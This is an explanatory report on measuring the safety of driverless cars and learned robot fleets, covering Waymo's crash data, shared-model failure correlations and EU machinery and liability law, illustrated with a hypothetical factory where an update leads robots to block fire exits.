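NHTSA's figure for 2023 was 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is lower, a fleet must drive at least 3 / 0.0000000126, or about 238 million, miles without a death. The fleet of 4,000 cars would need about 300 days. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the research organisation RAND, made the same calculation with an earlier rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles.

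The human death rate has fallen since 2023. NHTSA's early estimates were 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024 and 1.06 for the first half of 2025. At 1.06, the fleet would need to drive about 283 million miles, which would take 354 days. The assumed daily distance may also be too high. In autumn 2025, NHTSA estimated that 2,000 cars were driving 2 million miles a week, or about 140 miles a day each. At that pace, 4,000 cars would take about 14 months to drive even the original 238 million miles.

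Even a fleet twice as safe as the 2023 average has only a 22 per cent chance of passing the test by driving 238 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the distance needed to pass rises to about 376 million miles. The national average is also a rough standard for a robotaxi, since it includes rural highways, motorcycles and drunk drivers.

The software also changes during the test, which is a bigger difficulty. If the company replaces it every 60 days, each version drives only 48 million miles. With no deaths, the upper bound on that version's death rate is 6.25 per 100 million miles, about five times the human rate in 2023. The company can combine miles from several versions only by assuming that the changes did not make the car more dangerous.

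This assumption may be reasonable for a new screen layout, but the August 2025 release shows how a change in one part of the software can make an old feature harmful. Freezing the software for 300 days would give cleaner evidence but leave known faults uncorrected. A practical compromise is to rerun difficult scenes in simulation after every change, release each change in stages, and watch for events that are more common than deaths, such as injuries, hard braking and traffic violations.

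### Waymo's injury record

Injury crashes are common enough for a useful comparison between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's Kristofer Kusano and colleagues published one in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to the end of January that year. They compared the crashes Waymo reported under NHTSA's standing general order with human crash rates for similar vehicles and roads in the same places. Waymo had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths, 92 per cent fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. None of the 11 types of crash studied was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

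The differences between Waymo's crash rates and those of human drivers are the strongest evidence in favour of a uniform fleet. They are too large to blame on small errors in the human figures, and because the cars share a program, every car should benefit from whatever makes that program safe. Waymo cited the pedestrian result when it announced the school-bus recall, claiming "twelve times fewer" injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

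One objection is that the company's own staff designed the study and the company supplied both the mileage and the crash reports. Cruise's reports show that a company can leave out the most important facts about a crash, but Cruise did report that the crash had happened, which is nearly all that a count of crashes requires. The comparison also depends on estimates of how many minor crashes by human drivers are not reported to the police. This matters less for crashes with serious injuries, which people rarely fail to report, but there are so few of those that the size of the reduction is less certain.

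Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon safety expert, has argued that Waymo has not driven far enough to settle whether it causes fewer deaths than human drivers. That holds for this study, because at the human rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect only 0.7 deaths in the 56.7 million miles it covered. The study also ended before the August 2025 release and before Waymo opened freeway trips to the public, so it does not show how later software handles school buses or freeway construction zones.

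A fleet with a low injury rate can also have a serious shared fault. None of the school-bus violations in Waymo's recall led to a collision, so they would not have raised its crash rate. According to Maxwell, CNN reviewed records and videos of hundreds of incidents, such as cars that obstructed emergency workers or failed to give way to pedestrians. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Injury statistics are useful for measuring the harm done so far, and lists of incidents are also useful because a recurring violation may be a sign of harm to come.

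### Who answers for a violation

When a car has no driver to fine or disqualify, American law divides responsibility for a violation. NHTSA deals with the manufacturer over defects and crash reports, while states decide who gets a traffic citation and whether a company needs a permit. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for traffic offences. California's 2026 rules let police send the company a notice. In practice, Waymo is answerable as both manufacturer and owner, since it builds the system and owns the cars.

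Citations designed for individual drivers are hard to apply to a fleet. A person with 12 citations in seven weeks would probably lose their licence, but Waymo's cars had driven about 14 million miles in that time, so judging the company as one driver would be too harsh. Judging each car separately would be too lenient, because a single car might never get enough citations to cause concern. A regulator needs to look at the citation rate across the fleet and check whether the violations have a common cause.

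Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is closer to this approach. For a vehicle to count as self-driving, a company called the authorised self-driving entity must take responsibility for how it drives. If the vehicle travels with nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator has further duties, such as responding when it breaks down. One company can fill both roles. The safety standard must be at least that of careful and competent human drivers, which is higher than that of the average human driver used in most crash comparisons.

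If an authorised vehicle breaks a traffic law, the British regulator can require the company to correct the problem, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A violation on one journey therefore counts as evidence about the whole system. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Individual managers can also face prosecution. In America, Cruise's penalties fell on the company, although 11 employees involved in the briefings left.

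The British system is still untested because the government planned to bring the Act fully into force only in the second half of 2027. It will also depend on information from the companies it regulates. Compensation for injured people is a separate matter of civil liability, which in Europe includes product liability law.

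## Many robots, one learned control model

A learned control model, which turns camera images into movements, can run on robots from different makers in factories owned by different companies, whereas Waymo's software drives only Waymo's cars. A fault in a widely used control model could therefore appear at otherwise unconnected sites.

### How one model comes to control many robots

Most of these models start as a vision-language model, a network that has learned from images and text on the internet. Developers then train it on recordings of robots at work, as *AnyCamVLA* (2026) describes. The recordings pair camera images and instructions with the robot's movements. Researchers call the result a vision-language-action model. The earlier training helps the robot handle objects and phrases that the recordings lack. Unlike Amazon's DeepFleet, which forecasts traffic, a vision-language-action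 model controls the robot's arms and grippers directly.

Robots differ in their joints, grippers and camera positions, so developers usually record some demonstrations on each new type of robot and train the model further on them. Sometimes they skip this step. *ActProbe* (2026) trained a version of GR00T, Nvidia's model for humanoid robots, in a simulated household and ran it on a two-armed Unitree humanoid without further training. The robot had 12 attempts at putting a pear into a dish and 12 with a milk carton.

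Working robots can then supply more training data. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system in which up to 96 robots used π0, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence:

1. People demonstrate a task and later take over when a robot goes wrong. The model trains on both the demonstrations and the corrections.
2. The robots work without corrections. An operator marks each attempt as a success or a failure and resets the scene.
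3. After a failure, the system takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end. It searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, and typically keeps the ten best matches.
4. The model trains more often on what the successful robots did at those moments. It never imitates the failed attempts.
5. The updated model goes back to the fleet, and the cycle repeats.

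With data from 96 robots, success at packaging phones rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent. Two robots that had supplied no training data made 120 attempts with each version of the model, succeeding 95 times with the earlier version and 118 times with the later one. Larger fleets generally produced better models.

Bad lessons can spread the same way. If an operator keeps marking crushed boxes as successes, the model will train on those attempts, and every robot may start crushing boxes.

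The robots also relied on cloud computers to run the model. Local faults occurred every 22 minutes on average in the 96-robot run, but the robots lost only 1.3 per cent of their total time to them, because the system restarted the affected robot's software while the others carried on. These restarts do not protect the fleet from a bad update or a failure of the cloud service.

### Paid work, plans and demonstrations

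In one well-documented case of paid work, Digit, a humanoid robot from Agility Robotics, moves crates onto conveyor belts at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, owned by the logistics company GXO. GXO began trials in 2023 and signed a multi-year commercial contract in 2024, according to the Greek news report *Αυτό το ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ έχει ήδη μετακινήσει 100.000 κιβώτια* (ekriti.gr). In October 2026 the companies announced that Digit would start work at two more warehouses, in North Carolina and Tennessee, in early 2027.

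Digit had moved more than 100,000 crates at Flowery Branch by then. Even if it had moved them all since the end of 2024, that would be only about 150 a day, though the companies may have been repeating an older total. The count also doesn't show how much of Digit's movement a learned model controls.

Larger numbers are mostly for planned deployments or production. Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026) reported that the British company Humanoid expected to put 1,000 to 2,000 robots into the German supplier Schaeffler's factories by 2032. The first phase covers two German sites and runs from December 2026 to June 2027. The Chinese company AgiBot said it had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026 and shipped 9,700 in the first half of the year, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*. But buyers also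 use humanoids for tourism, research and education, and AgiBot's totals do not separate these uses from factory work.

The 96 robots in the fleet-learning study handled real objects, but people reset each scene and marked the results, so the study was closer to an experiment than to production. Companies have documented some paid use of shared learned models, but on a small scale compared with Amazon's million warehouse robots. The risk of a single learned model stopping several factories at once is therefore mainly a future one, and most of the evidence about it comes from laboratory tests.

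### Moving the camera, the lights and the objects

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. It varied seven features of the tasks, including the camera position, lighting, placement of objects and wording of the instruction. The benchmark has 10,030 altered tasks, with one attempt at each, according to *SimpleMemVLA* (2026). The table gives the percentage of successes for five of the models, with the number of altered tasks in brackets. OpenVLA-OFT is a variant of OpenVLA, and π0-FAST of π0.

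| Model | Unaltered tasks | Camera moved (1,599) | Lighting changed (1,142) | Objects added or moved (1,525) | Instruction reworded (1,537) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 28.5 | 23.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 88.7 | 74.2 | 79.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 85.0 | 68.9 | 58.8 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 68.8 | 61.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 1.8 | 69.0 | 31.9 | 69.6 |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, and some were, such as turning the camera by 2 to 10 degrees. But others, such as moving the camera to twice its original distance, were larger than most accidents on a factory floor would cause.

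Lighting mattered less for models that also used a camera on the robot's wrist, which keeps a close view of the object. With only the external camera blacked out, three such models still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of attempts. OpenVLA, which uses only the external camera, did badly when the lighting changed. But covering the wrist camera cut the success rate of π0.5, a later version of π0, to 2 per cent in *MolmoSpaces* (2026).

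The models appear more tolerant of new wording than they are. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well with no instruction. When the instruction named a different target, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped nearly to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) likewise attributes scores above 90 per cent largely to memorised responses. A supervisor who tells such a robot to leave one object alone and fetch another may find that the new instruction has no effect.

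More varied training can fix some of these weaknesses. With more than 20,000 extra simulated demonstrations, a version of OpenVLA-OFT improved from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent on tasks with a moved camera, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose. Newer models' performance still varies widely under different changes. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost just 1.6 percentage points when the lighting changed, but fell from 88.6 to 9.8 per cent when the camera moved.

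An average can also hide changes in which tasks fail. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) ran GR00T N1.5 on 80 simulated household episodes, with and without changes such as a turned camera or different lighting. It completed 59 normally and 44 after the larger of two camera turns. Under the strongest lighting change it completed 57, but ten episodes that had succeeded now failed and eight that had failed now succeeded. Some of these switches may be due to chance, but an operator who watched only the average would miss any that the lighting caused.

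Tests on physical robots are smaller. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a model trained with three camera positions and tested with three new ones, with 30 attempts at each. Ordinary training gave 20, 17 and 11 successes, and an improved method gave 24, 23 and 20. In the physical tests of *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), extra objects on the table reduced performance the most and lighting the least. Extra objects had hardly affected several of the models that Fei and colleagues tested in simulation, so a simulation may not rank the dangers correctly for a particular site.

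These experiments test one robot at a time. Robots that run the same model and have the same cameras very probably share the same weaknesses, but they fail together only if the trigger is also shared. A forklift that knocks one robot's camera out of place disables only that robot, while a contractor who fits new camera brackets to the whole fleet could disable every robot on the first morning.

The tests also count unfinished tasks rather than injuries or damage, and don't measure how quickly anyone would notice a fleet-wide fault. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other machines that run AI, lists the spread of unsafe behaviour across a fleet through a malicious update or corrupted map as a topic for future research.

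### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A company worried about a shared weakness might run a second model on part of its fleet. This helps only if the second model succeeds where the first fails, and Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs gives reason to doubt that it will.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) gives results for ten control models, some apparently variants of one another, after the objects in a simulated scene had moved. Each model had 50 attempts at each task. At fetching a bowl from the centre of the table, two models always failed and four always succeeded. In another task with a bowl, the ten models together succeeded once in 500 attempts. If a fleet had been running a model that failed the first task, switching half the robots to a different model could have let that half succeed, but the switch would almost certainly not have helped with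 the second task.

In *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four models on the same 600 simulated set-ups and compared them in pairs. Both models succeeded in 2,588 of the 3,600 comparisons, only one failed in 923, and both failed in 89. The pairing of OpenVLA with OpenVLA-OFT accounted for 64 of the shared failures, and the other five pairings accounted for 25. This may be because those two models have common origins, or because they failed more often than the others.

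*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested more directly whether shared components produce shared errors, though not in robots. It measured how often every model in a group failed on the same person, and divided this by the rate expected if their errors were independent. For example, if two models each misjudge 10 per cent of people, independent errors would overlap for 1 per cent of people. If both models in fact misjudge the same 3 per cent, the ratio is 3.

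The researchers first trained models on credit records, census data and similar sources to predict, for example, whether someone had a job or health insurance. They either trained all the models on the same people's records or gave each model different records from the same source. Across three datasets and four types of model, using the same records generally produced more shared errors, with some exceptions. The models' overall error rates were nearly the same either way, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

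Sharing a base model had mixed effects on how many errors models shared. In tests on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch shared more errors than models adapted from CLIP, a general image model. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suspected that CLIP's much broader training data had kept the adapted models from learning quirks of the photograph collection. In tests on text, models shared the most errors when developers left the base model unchanged and trained only a small final layer. But adjusting fewer than 0.1 per cent of the base model's parameters led to about as many shared errors as adjusting all of them.

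If the same holds for robots, two companies that buy different models could still have similar failures because both models learned from the same public recordings. Failures at two factories that train the same base model on their own demonstrations might differ more than expected. An operator would have to measure how much the failures overlap, because the models' names are a poor guide.

Newer measurements come mostly from language models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model on forecasting questions, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together. The study covered four families of models, and the correlation was 0.59 in one of them and 0.83 in another. The number of independent forecasters that N equally correlated ones are worth is

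N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. Ten copies with ρ = 0.68 are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Software written by language models has a similar problem. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents had written using 23 models, and again found many shared failures.

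High correlation does not prove that models copied anything from each other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can agree more often than chance because both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. The cause matters to a developer who wants to reduce the overlap, but it makes little difference to an operator deciding whether to buy a second model, because both halves of the fleet stop whenever the two models fail together.

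### Two models, each on half the fleet

Suppose a site replaces all its lamps, and each control model has a 2% chance of failing under the new light. If a model fails, every robot running it fails, so a fleet that runs a single model has a 2% chance of failing entirely.

Now suppose two models each run half the fleet. If p is the probability that each fails and ρ is the correlation between their failures, both fail with probability

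p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two robots each fail with probability 0.02 and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.02² = 0.0004. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.0004 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0102. The second term is the effect of common causes, which β represents in the beta-factor model.

| Arrangement | Whole fleet fails | Exactly half fails | At least half fails |
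|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.0200 | 0 | 0.0200 |
| Two models, independent | 0.0004 | 0.0392 | 0.0396 |
| Two models, correlation 0.5 | 0.0102 | 0.0196 | 0.0298 |

The correlated pair roughly halves the risk of a total stoppage but raises the chance that at least half the fleet fails from 0.02 to about 0.03. The average share of robots that fail is 2 per cent in every row. Ignoring the cost of the second model, the pair is therefore better if losing the whole fleet is more than twice as bad as losing half.

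Suppose a taxi company has 100 cars and ten recovery crews. If all 100 cars stop at once, they stand in the road for a total of 16,500 minutes. If 50 stop, the total is only 4,500, because the crews reach the last car much sooner. If one model runs every car and has a 0.02 chance of failing in each new situation, the expected total is 0.02 × 16,500 = 330 minutes per situation. If two such models each run half the cars and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, the expected total is about 257 minutes, or 22 per cent less.

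A production line that needs every robot stops whether half of them fail or all of them do. Using a second control model on such a line would raise the chance of a stoppage by about half.

A second model also needs its own tests, updates and staff who understand it. By the earlier rule of 3/n, 3,000 attempts without a failure put a 95 per cent upper limit of 0.001 on one model's failure rate. If the company divides those attempts equally between two models, the limit for each is 0.002. Each model also learns more slowly if it is trained only on data from its own half of the fleet. If both learn from the pooled data, their errors may become more alike, as they did when Bommasani and colleagues gave their models the same records.

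Identical robots that run two control models still share hardware and a network. A security flaw in a type of robot may exist in every unit. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists shared vulnerabilities among the dangers of building many AI systems on a few models.

For most sites, the modest benefit probably does not justify running another model on half the fleet. The case for a second model is stronger where a total stoppage would be far worse than a partial one, and where the two models have failed in different situations when tested on that site's own tasks.

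### Staged rollout of a learned model

A staged rollout is cheaper because the company develops only one model. The system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* already lets robots run different versions at the same time, so it could update a few of them first. Testing an update before release on robots that supplied no training data is also sensible, but 120 attempts would have only an 11 per cent chance of revealing a new fault that affects one attempt in 1,000.

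Suppose a company gives the update to five of its 100 robots for a week, and each makes 500 attempts a day. That is 17,500 attempts, so the new fault would appear about 17 or 18 times. But if the model normally fails in 2 per cent of attempts, the company would already expect 350 failures that week. Chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about 18, so the company would struggle to notice the new fault in the total. Someone would have to look at the individual failures and see that some were of a new kind.

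On a staffed site, a worker might notice that five robots had begun to drop boxes in an odd way. To catch this on a lights-out site, the company would need to review recordings or use software that sorts failures by type. It would also have to choose the trial robots carefully, because five robots in the best-lit aisle would reveal little about the rest of the building.

A staged rollout can miss a weakness that the old and new versions share, like Waymo's flooding fault. For example, if low winter sun through a skylight causes errors in both versions, a second model might still work correctly. Staged rollout and a second model therefore protect against partly different faults. Staged rollout is the better first investment because updates are frequent and a trial costs little.

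### Humanoid standards and the Figure lawsuit

Many safety rules for industrial robots assume that a machine becomes safe when it loses power. But a humanoid that balances on two legs falls over, perhaps onto someone. To stop safely, it may have to crouch or sit down, which requires working balance software. If the robots have to be stopped because of a fault in that shared software, the usual emergency stop may be unsafe for the whole fleet.

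International standards do not yet fully cover such machines. The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was developed around arms that stay in one place. When ISO revised it in 2025, a separate standard for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance, ISO 25785-1, was still in development. Makers and buyers of walking robots therefore had to rely on general machinery standards and their own risk assessments, which gave the builder's safety staff a lot of influence.

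Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

Gruendel says he warned that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that Figure "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to potential investors, according to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that the change came in the same month that Figure closed a large funding round that valued it at $39 billion.

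Figure denies the claims. It says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will discredit his allegations in court. Gruendel says that at the time, the company cited a vague change in business direction. Testimony and internal messages may help a court decide between these accounts, but the complaint and denial alone do not establish whether the robots were dangerous.

An engineer in Gruendel's position checks a design that every unit will share, so one person's warning may matter to every site that uses the robot, most of all to a lights-out factory.

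## European machinery and liability law applied to a factory without workers

In the European Union, a company like Figure would have to assess its robots' risks and declare them safe before selling them. European product law therefore applies earlier than OSHA oversight does, but it still depends on somebody noticing a fault that appears after the sale.

Few factories do without people entirely. FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, has run lights-out production near Mount Fuji since 2001. In 2003 the company said that robots there built about 50 other robots a day and could work unattended for up to 30 days. Philips' shaver factory in Drachten, in the Netherlands, had 128 robot arms working three shifts a day in 2012, but several dozen people still worked each shift. Even a plant that runs unattended needs people to bring materials, take away products and repair what breaks.

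Robot arms mostly stay where the installer bolted them down. Mobile robots can end up where people need to walk.

### The night the robots block the exits

Suppose a pump factory in an EU country buys 200 identical mobile robots in March 2027 to carry parts between machine tools on the night shift. One technician is in the building at night, and a supervisor watches the robots from an office 300 kilometres away. The robots' builder has 8,000 robots running the same software in 40 factories.

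One afternoon in October 2027, the builder installs an update on all 200 robots. The new route planner sends waiting robots to any large patch of empty floor. The factory keeps the floor in front of its six fire exits empty, but nobody has marked those areas as forbidden on the robots' map. By 2 am the next night, four robots stand in front of each exit. A charger starts to smoke. The technician finds the nearest exit blocked, breathes in smoke while looking for another way out, and spends a week in hospital.

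A 1989 EU directive on workplace safety requires employers to keep emergency exits and the routes to them clear at all times. This protects the technician even though she is the only worker in the building, and the factory cannot transfer the duty to the builder. Inspectors enforce the directive one workplace at a time, so an inspection here would not help the other 39 factories unless someone passed on the warning.

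### One machine or two hundred

The builder's main duties come from the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on machinery* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive. European Sources Online's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery* dates its publication to 29 June 2023, and it applies 42 months after it entered into force. CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* gives that date as 20 January 2027 and adds that machines lawfully sold before then stay under the old directive. If the factory bought half its robots in 2026 and the rest after that date, different laws would cover the two groups even if they ran the same software update.

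Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess its risks, design it to meet many safety requirements, and sign a declaration that it meets them. The law also treats several machines as one if someone has arranged and controlled them to work as a whole towards the same end. The risk assessment must then cover how they affect each other.

It is debatable whether 200 robots under one fleet program form a single machine in this sense. Each robot is complete and could carry a crate alone. But a test in the European Commission's guide to the old directive was whether the operation of each unit directly affects the others, and robots that queue behind one another clearly meet it. The answer matters because a builder that assesses robots singly could, in good faith, treat one robot pausing by a door as a minor nuisance and miss the danger of 24 pausing there together.

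Under European machinery law, a builder that supplies the robots and fleet software as a working system is the manufacturer of the whole system. If the factory's operator combines robots, machine tools and automatic doors for its own use, the operator becomes the manufacturer of that combination and takes on the same duties.

The builder would have a weak defence if it argued that a parked robot injures nobody and that the fire caused the harm. The requirements apply in foreseeable abnormal situations as well as in normal use, and fire is one of the most foreseeable. Errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and the movement of an autonomous mobile machine must take account of the risks in the area where it works. The builder has a better argument if the factory's operator never told it where the exits were.

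### Supervising the robots from a distance

The Regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery that can perform all its essential safety functions in its working area without an operator's constant involvement. Such a machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. The hypothetical robots detect people well, and none of them hits the technician.

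Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function that gives a remote human supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and warns them of any danger that requires intervention. The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. The machine must perform its own safety functions even while carrying out these commands, so a mistaken command should not make it run someone over.

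These rules suit a single robot, but there is no limit on how many robots one person may supervise. Suppose four robots block each exit, and the supervisor needs 90 seconds to check the cameras and move one robot. She could clear the technician's exit in six minutes and all six exits in 36. But if all 200 robots send alerts and her screen lists them in random order, she would have to deal with about 161 robots on average before any given exit was clear, which would take about four hours. As in the San Francisco blackout, sorting the requests better would help more than adding a few staff.

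The supervisory function must also allow its three actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's surroundings, directly or by camera. This prevents her from driving a robot into someone she can't see. In thick smoke, however, it would also prevent her from moving the robots away from the exits and, read literally, even from stopping them remotely.

A further rule requires that a machine be unable to operate when its supervisory function is inactive. This is a sensible precaution for one robot, but if all 8,000 robots report through one cloud service, a failure of that service would have to stop the robots in all 40 factories. The Regulation also requires that a lost wireless connection not lead to a hazardous situation, so the builder should plan where the robots come to rest. A robot that parks away from the exits before it shuts down would satisfy both rules, provided it can navigate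 without the connection.

The law requires a warning sound or light on unsupervised machines whose faults could endanger people. The technician would probably notice it, but if the building were empty one night, the next person to need the warning would be whoever came in.

### Who checks the update

A notified body, an organisation independent of the builder, must assess safety functions that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". If a learned model detects people and triggers the brakes, the notified body must assess that system, but not necessarily the rest of the robot. One option is a type examination, in which the notified body examines the design and a representative specimen, and the builder then ensures that later units match. A single approval can therefore cover every copy of the robot in Europe, and a mistake in that approval can affect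 them all.

Lawyers could disagree about whether "self-evolving" covers a neural network that the builder trains once and then freezes, so that it never changes in the factory. The law's introductory text excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving" that only executes programmed functions, and a builder could claim that a frozen network fits this exclusion. But the same text justifies outside assessment by the opacity of these systems and their dependence on data, and freezing a network removes neither. Covering frozen networks therefore better serves the purpose of the rule.

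The route planner would not need this check on either reading, because it organises work rather than protecting people. Nobody outside the company therefore has to examine it before the first sale. The law has no separate category for mobile robots, so builders may normally assess their own robots.

Nor does the October update trigger a new assessment. The law requires one after a "substantial modification", which has to meet three conditions:

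1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
2. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
3. The remedy requires new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

The builder planned its own update, so the first condition fails. The third probably fails too, because the builder could clear the exits by restoring the old software. The change might therefore not count as substantial even if the factory's own engineer had made it without permission. If it had counted, the factory would have become the manufacturer for the affected equipment and had to repeat the assessment.

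This narrow definition is defensible because builders release many harmless updates, and formally assessing each one could delay urgent corrections. Under the law, the original risk assessment should address foreseeable updates. But in March 2027 the builder could hardly have assessed a route planner that it had not yet written. The Regulation does not specifically require a staged rollout, although one would have been an easy safeguard, since five robots waiting by the doors would have shown the problem without blocking all six exits.

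### Records that only an authority can request

After the accident, investigators would want to know which software each robot was running. The robot must identify the software it needs to operate safely and make that information easily accessible at all times. It must also collect evidence of changes to its installed software or settings. The system must log each later version of the safety software and keep the log for five years after that version is uploaded. In self-evolving machines, it must also record data on the software's safety-related decisions and keep the data for one year.

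The duties cover the incident only partly. The person-detection program is safety software, but a builder could argue that the route planner is not. The builder could then leave the planner's versions out of the five-year log. The broader duty to record changes covers software installed on the machine. A planner that runs in the cloud is clearly covered only if the fleet and its server count as one machine.

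The five-year and one-year records exist "exclusively" to show compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The law gives the technician and her union no right to see them. The authority can also demand source code if it needs the code to check compliance, so it can get more information than OSHA would find in an employer's injury log. But the authority must have a reason to ask, and 40 factories may hold 8,000 separate records of the same update without anyone comparing them.

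### What the 2026 changes to the AI Act removed

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets further requirements for high-risk AI, such as those on training data and quality management. These would originally have applied directly to certain AI safety components in machines. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the EU published an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, on 24 July 2026. This law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a different list in the AI Act, and the requirements no longer apply to machinery directly.

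According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer will in principle not have to assess an AI safety component under the AI Act and then the whole machine under machinery law. The Commission must instead add the requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

Industry argued that two sets of checks would duplicate each other. The European Parliament wanted to exempt other regulated products as well, such as toys and medical devices, and the dispute nearly ended the negotiations (Caroli, 2026, *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*). For several of those sectors, the final law only lets the Commission limit the AI Act where existing rules are similar (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*).

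Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that machinery now has no equivalent AI rules for two years. Its example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a pedestrian and leaves no record from which the driver could learn why. The objection is partly right, because the Machinery Regulation has no comparable rules on training data and the driver would not have access to the records it requires. But from January 2027 the regulation requires outside assessment and decision records for self-evolving safety systems, so the gap is smaller than the article suggests.

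Moving machinery to the other list caused at most part of the delay. Caroli notes that the same amending law postponed the high-risk rules for AI in all regulated products until 2 August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get its AI requirements at about the same time as other products. If the Commission is late, workers will have lost some protection because of the move.

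None of this would have kept the exits clear. The AI Act's original rules would probably not have covered the route planner either, because it is probably not a safety component.

### Certifying a robot and assessing an installation

Technical standards spell out the law's general requirements. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published for this purpose, its machine is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Until such standards are available, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to consider the state of science and technology.

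The industrial robot standard ISO 10218 has two parts. Part 1 covers the robot as its maker supplies it, including its stopping functions and speed limits. Part 2 covers the robot's application and the cell around it, including the tool, the workpiece, the fences and the places where people enter. The 2025 revision made the requirements for safety functions more explicit, incorporated earlier guidance on people and robots working side by side, and added requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety.

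The division is useful because a robot that is safe in a laboratory may be fitted with a knife in a factory, so a certificate for the arm does not establish that the installation is safe. In the pump factory, ISO 10218 would cover the arms that load the machine tools. The mobile robots would come mainly under ISO 3691-4, a standard for driverless industrial trucks that also covers the zones in which they drive.

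A good assessment of the installation could have found the unmarked exits. The assessor would have walked round the building, compared the doors with the robots' map, and asked what happens when someone presses the emergency stop. At 2 am, pressing it would have left the robots where they were. But the assessor would have visited before the factory opened, when the old planner parked robots elsewhere. The layout did not change in October, so nobody on site had an obvious reason to call the assessor back.

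### Who can claim compensation

The technician could claim compensation from the builder under the *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024). She would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the builder was careless. Software counts as a product, whether it comes inside a robot or from the cloud, but free software developed outside a business is exempt.

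Under the 1985 law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from an update within the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The robots' builder can therefore be liable for such a defect even if the robots worked perfectly when it sold them.

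The technician has no access to the builder's files, so the directive helps her to prove her case:

1. She presents enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the builder to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the builder does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the robots broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused it.
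3. If the technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect was likely.
4. The builder can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

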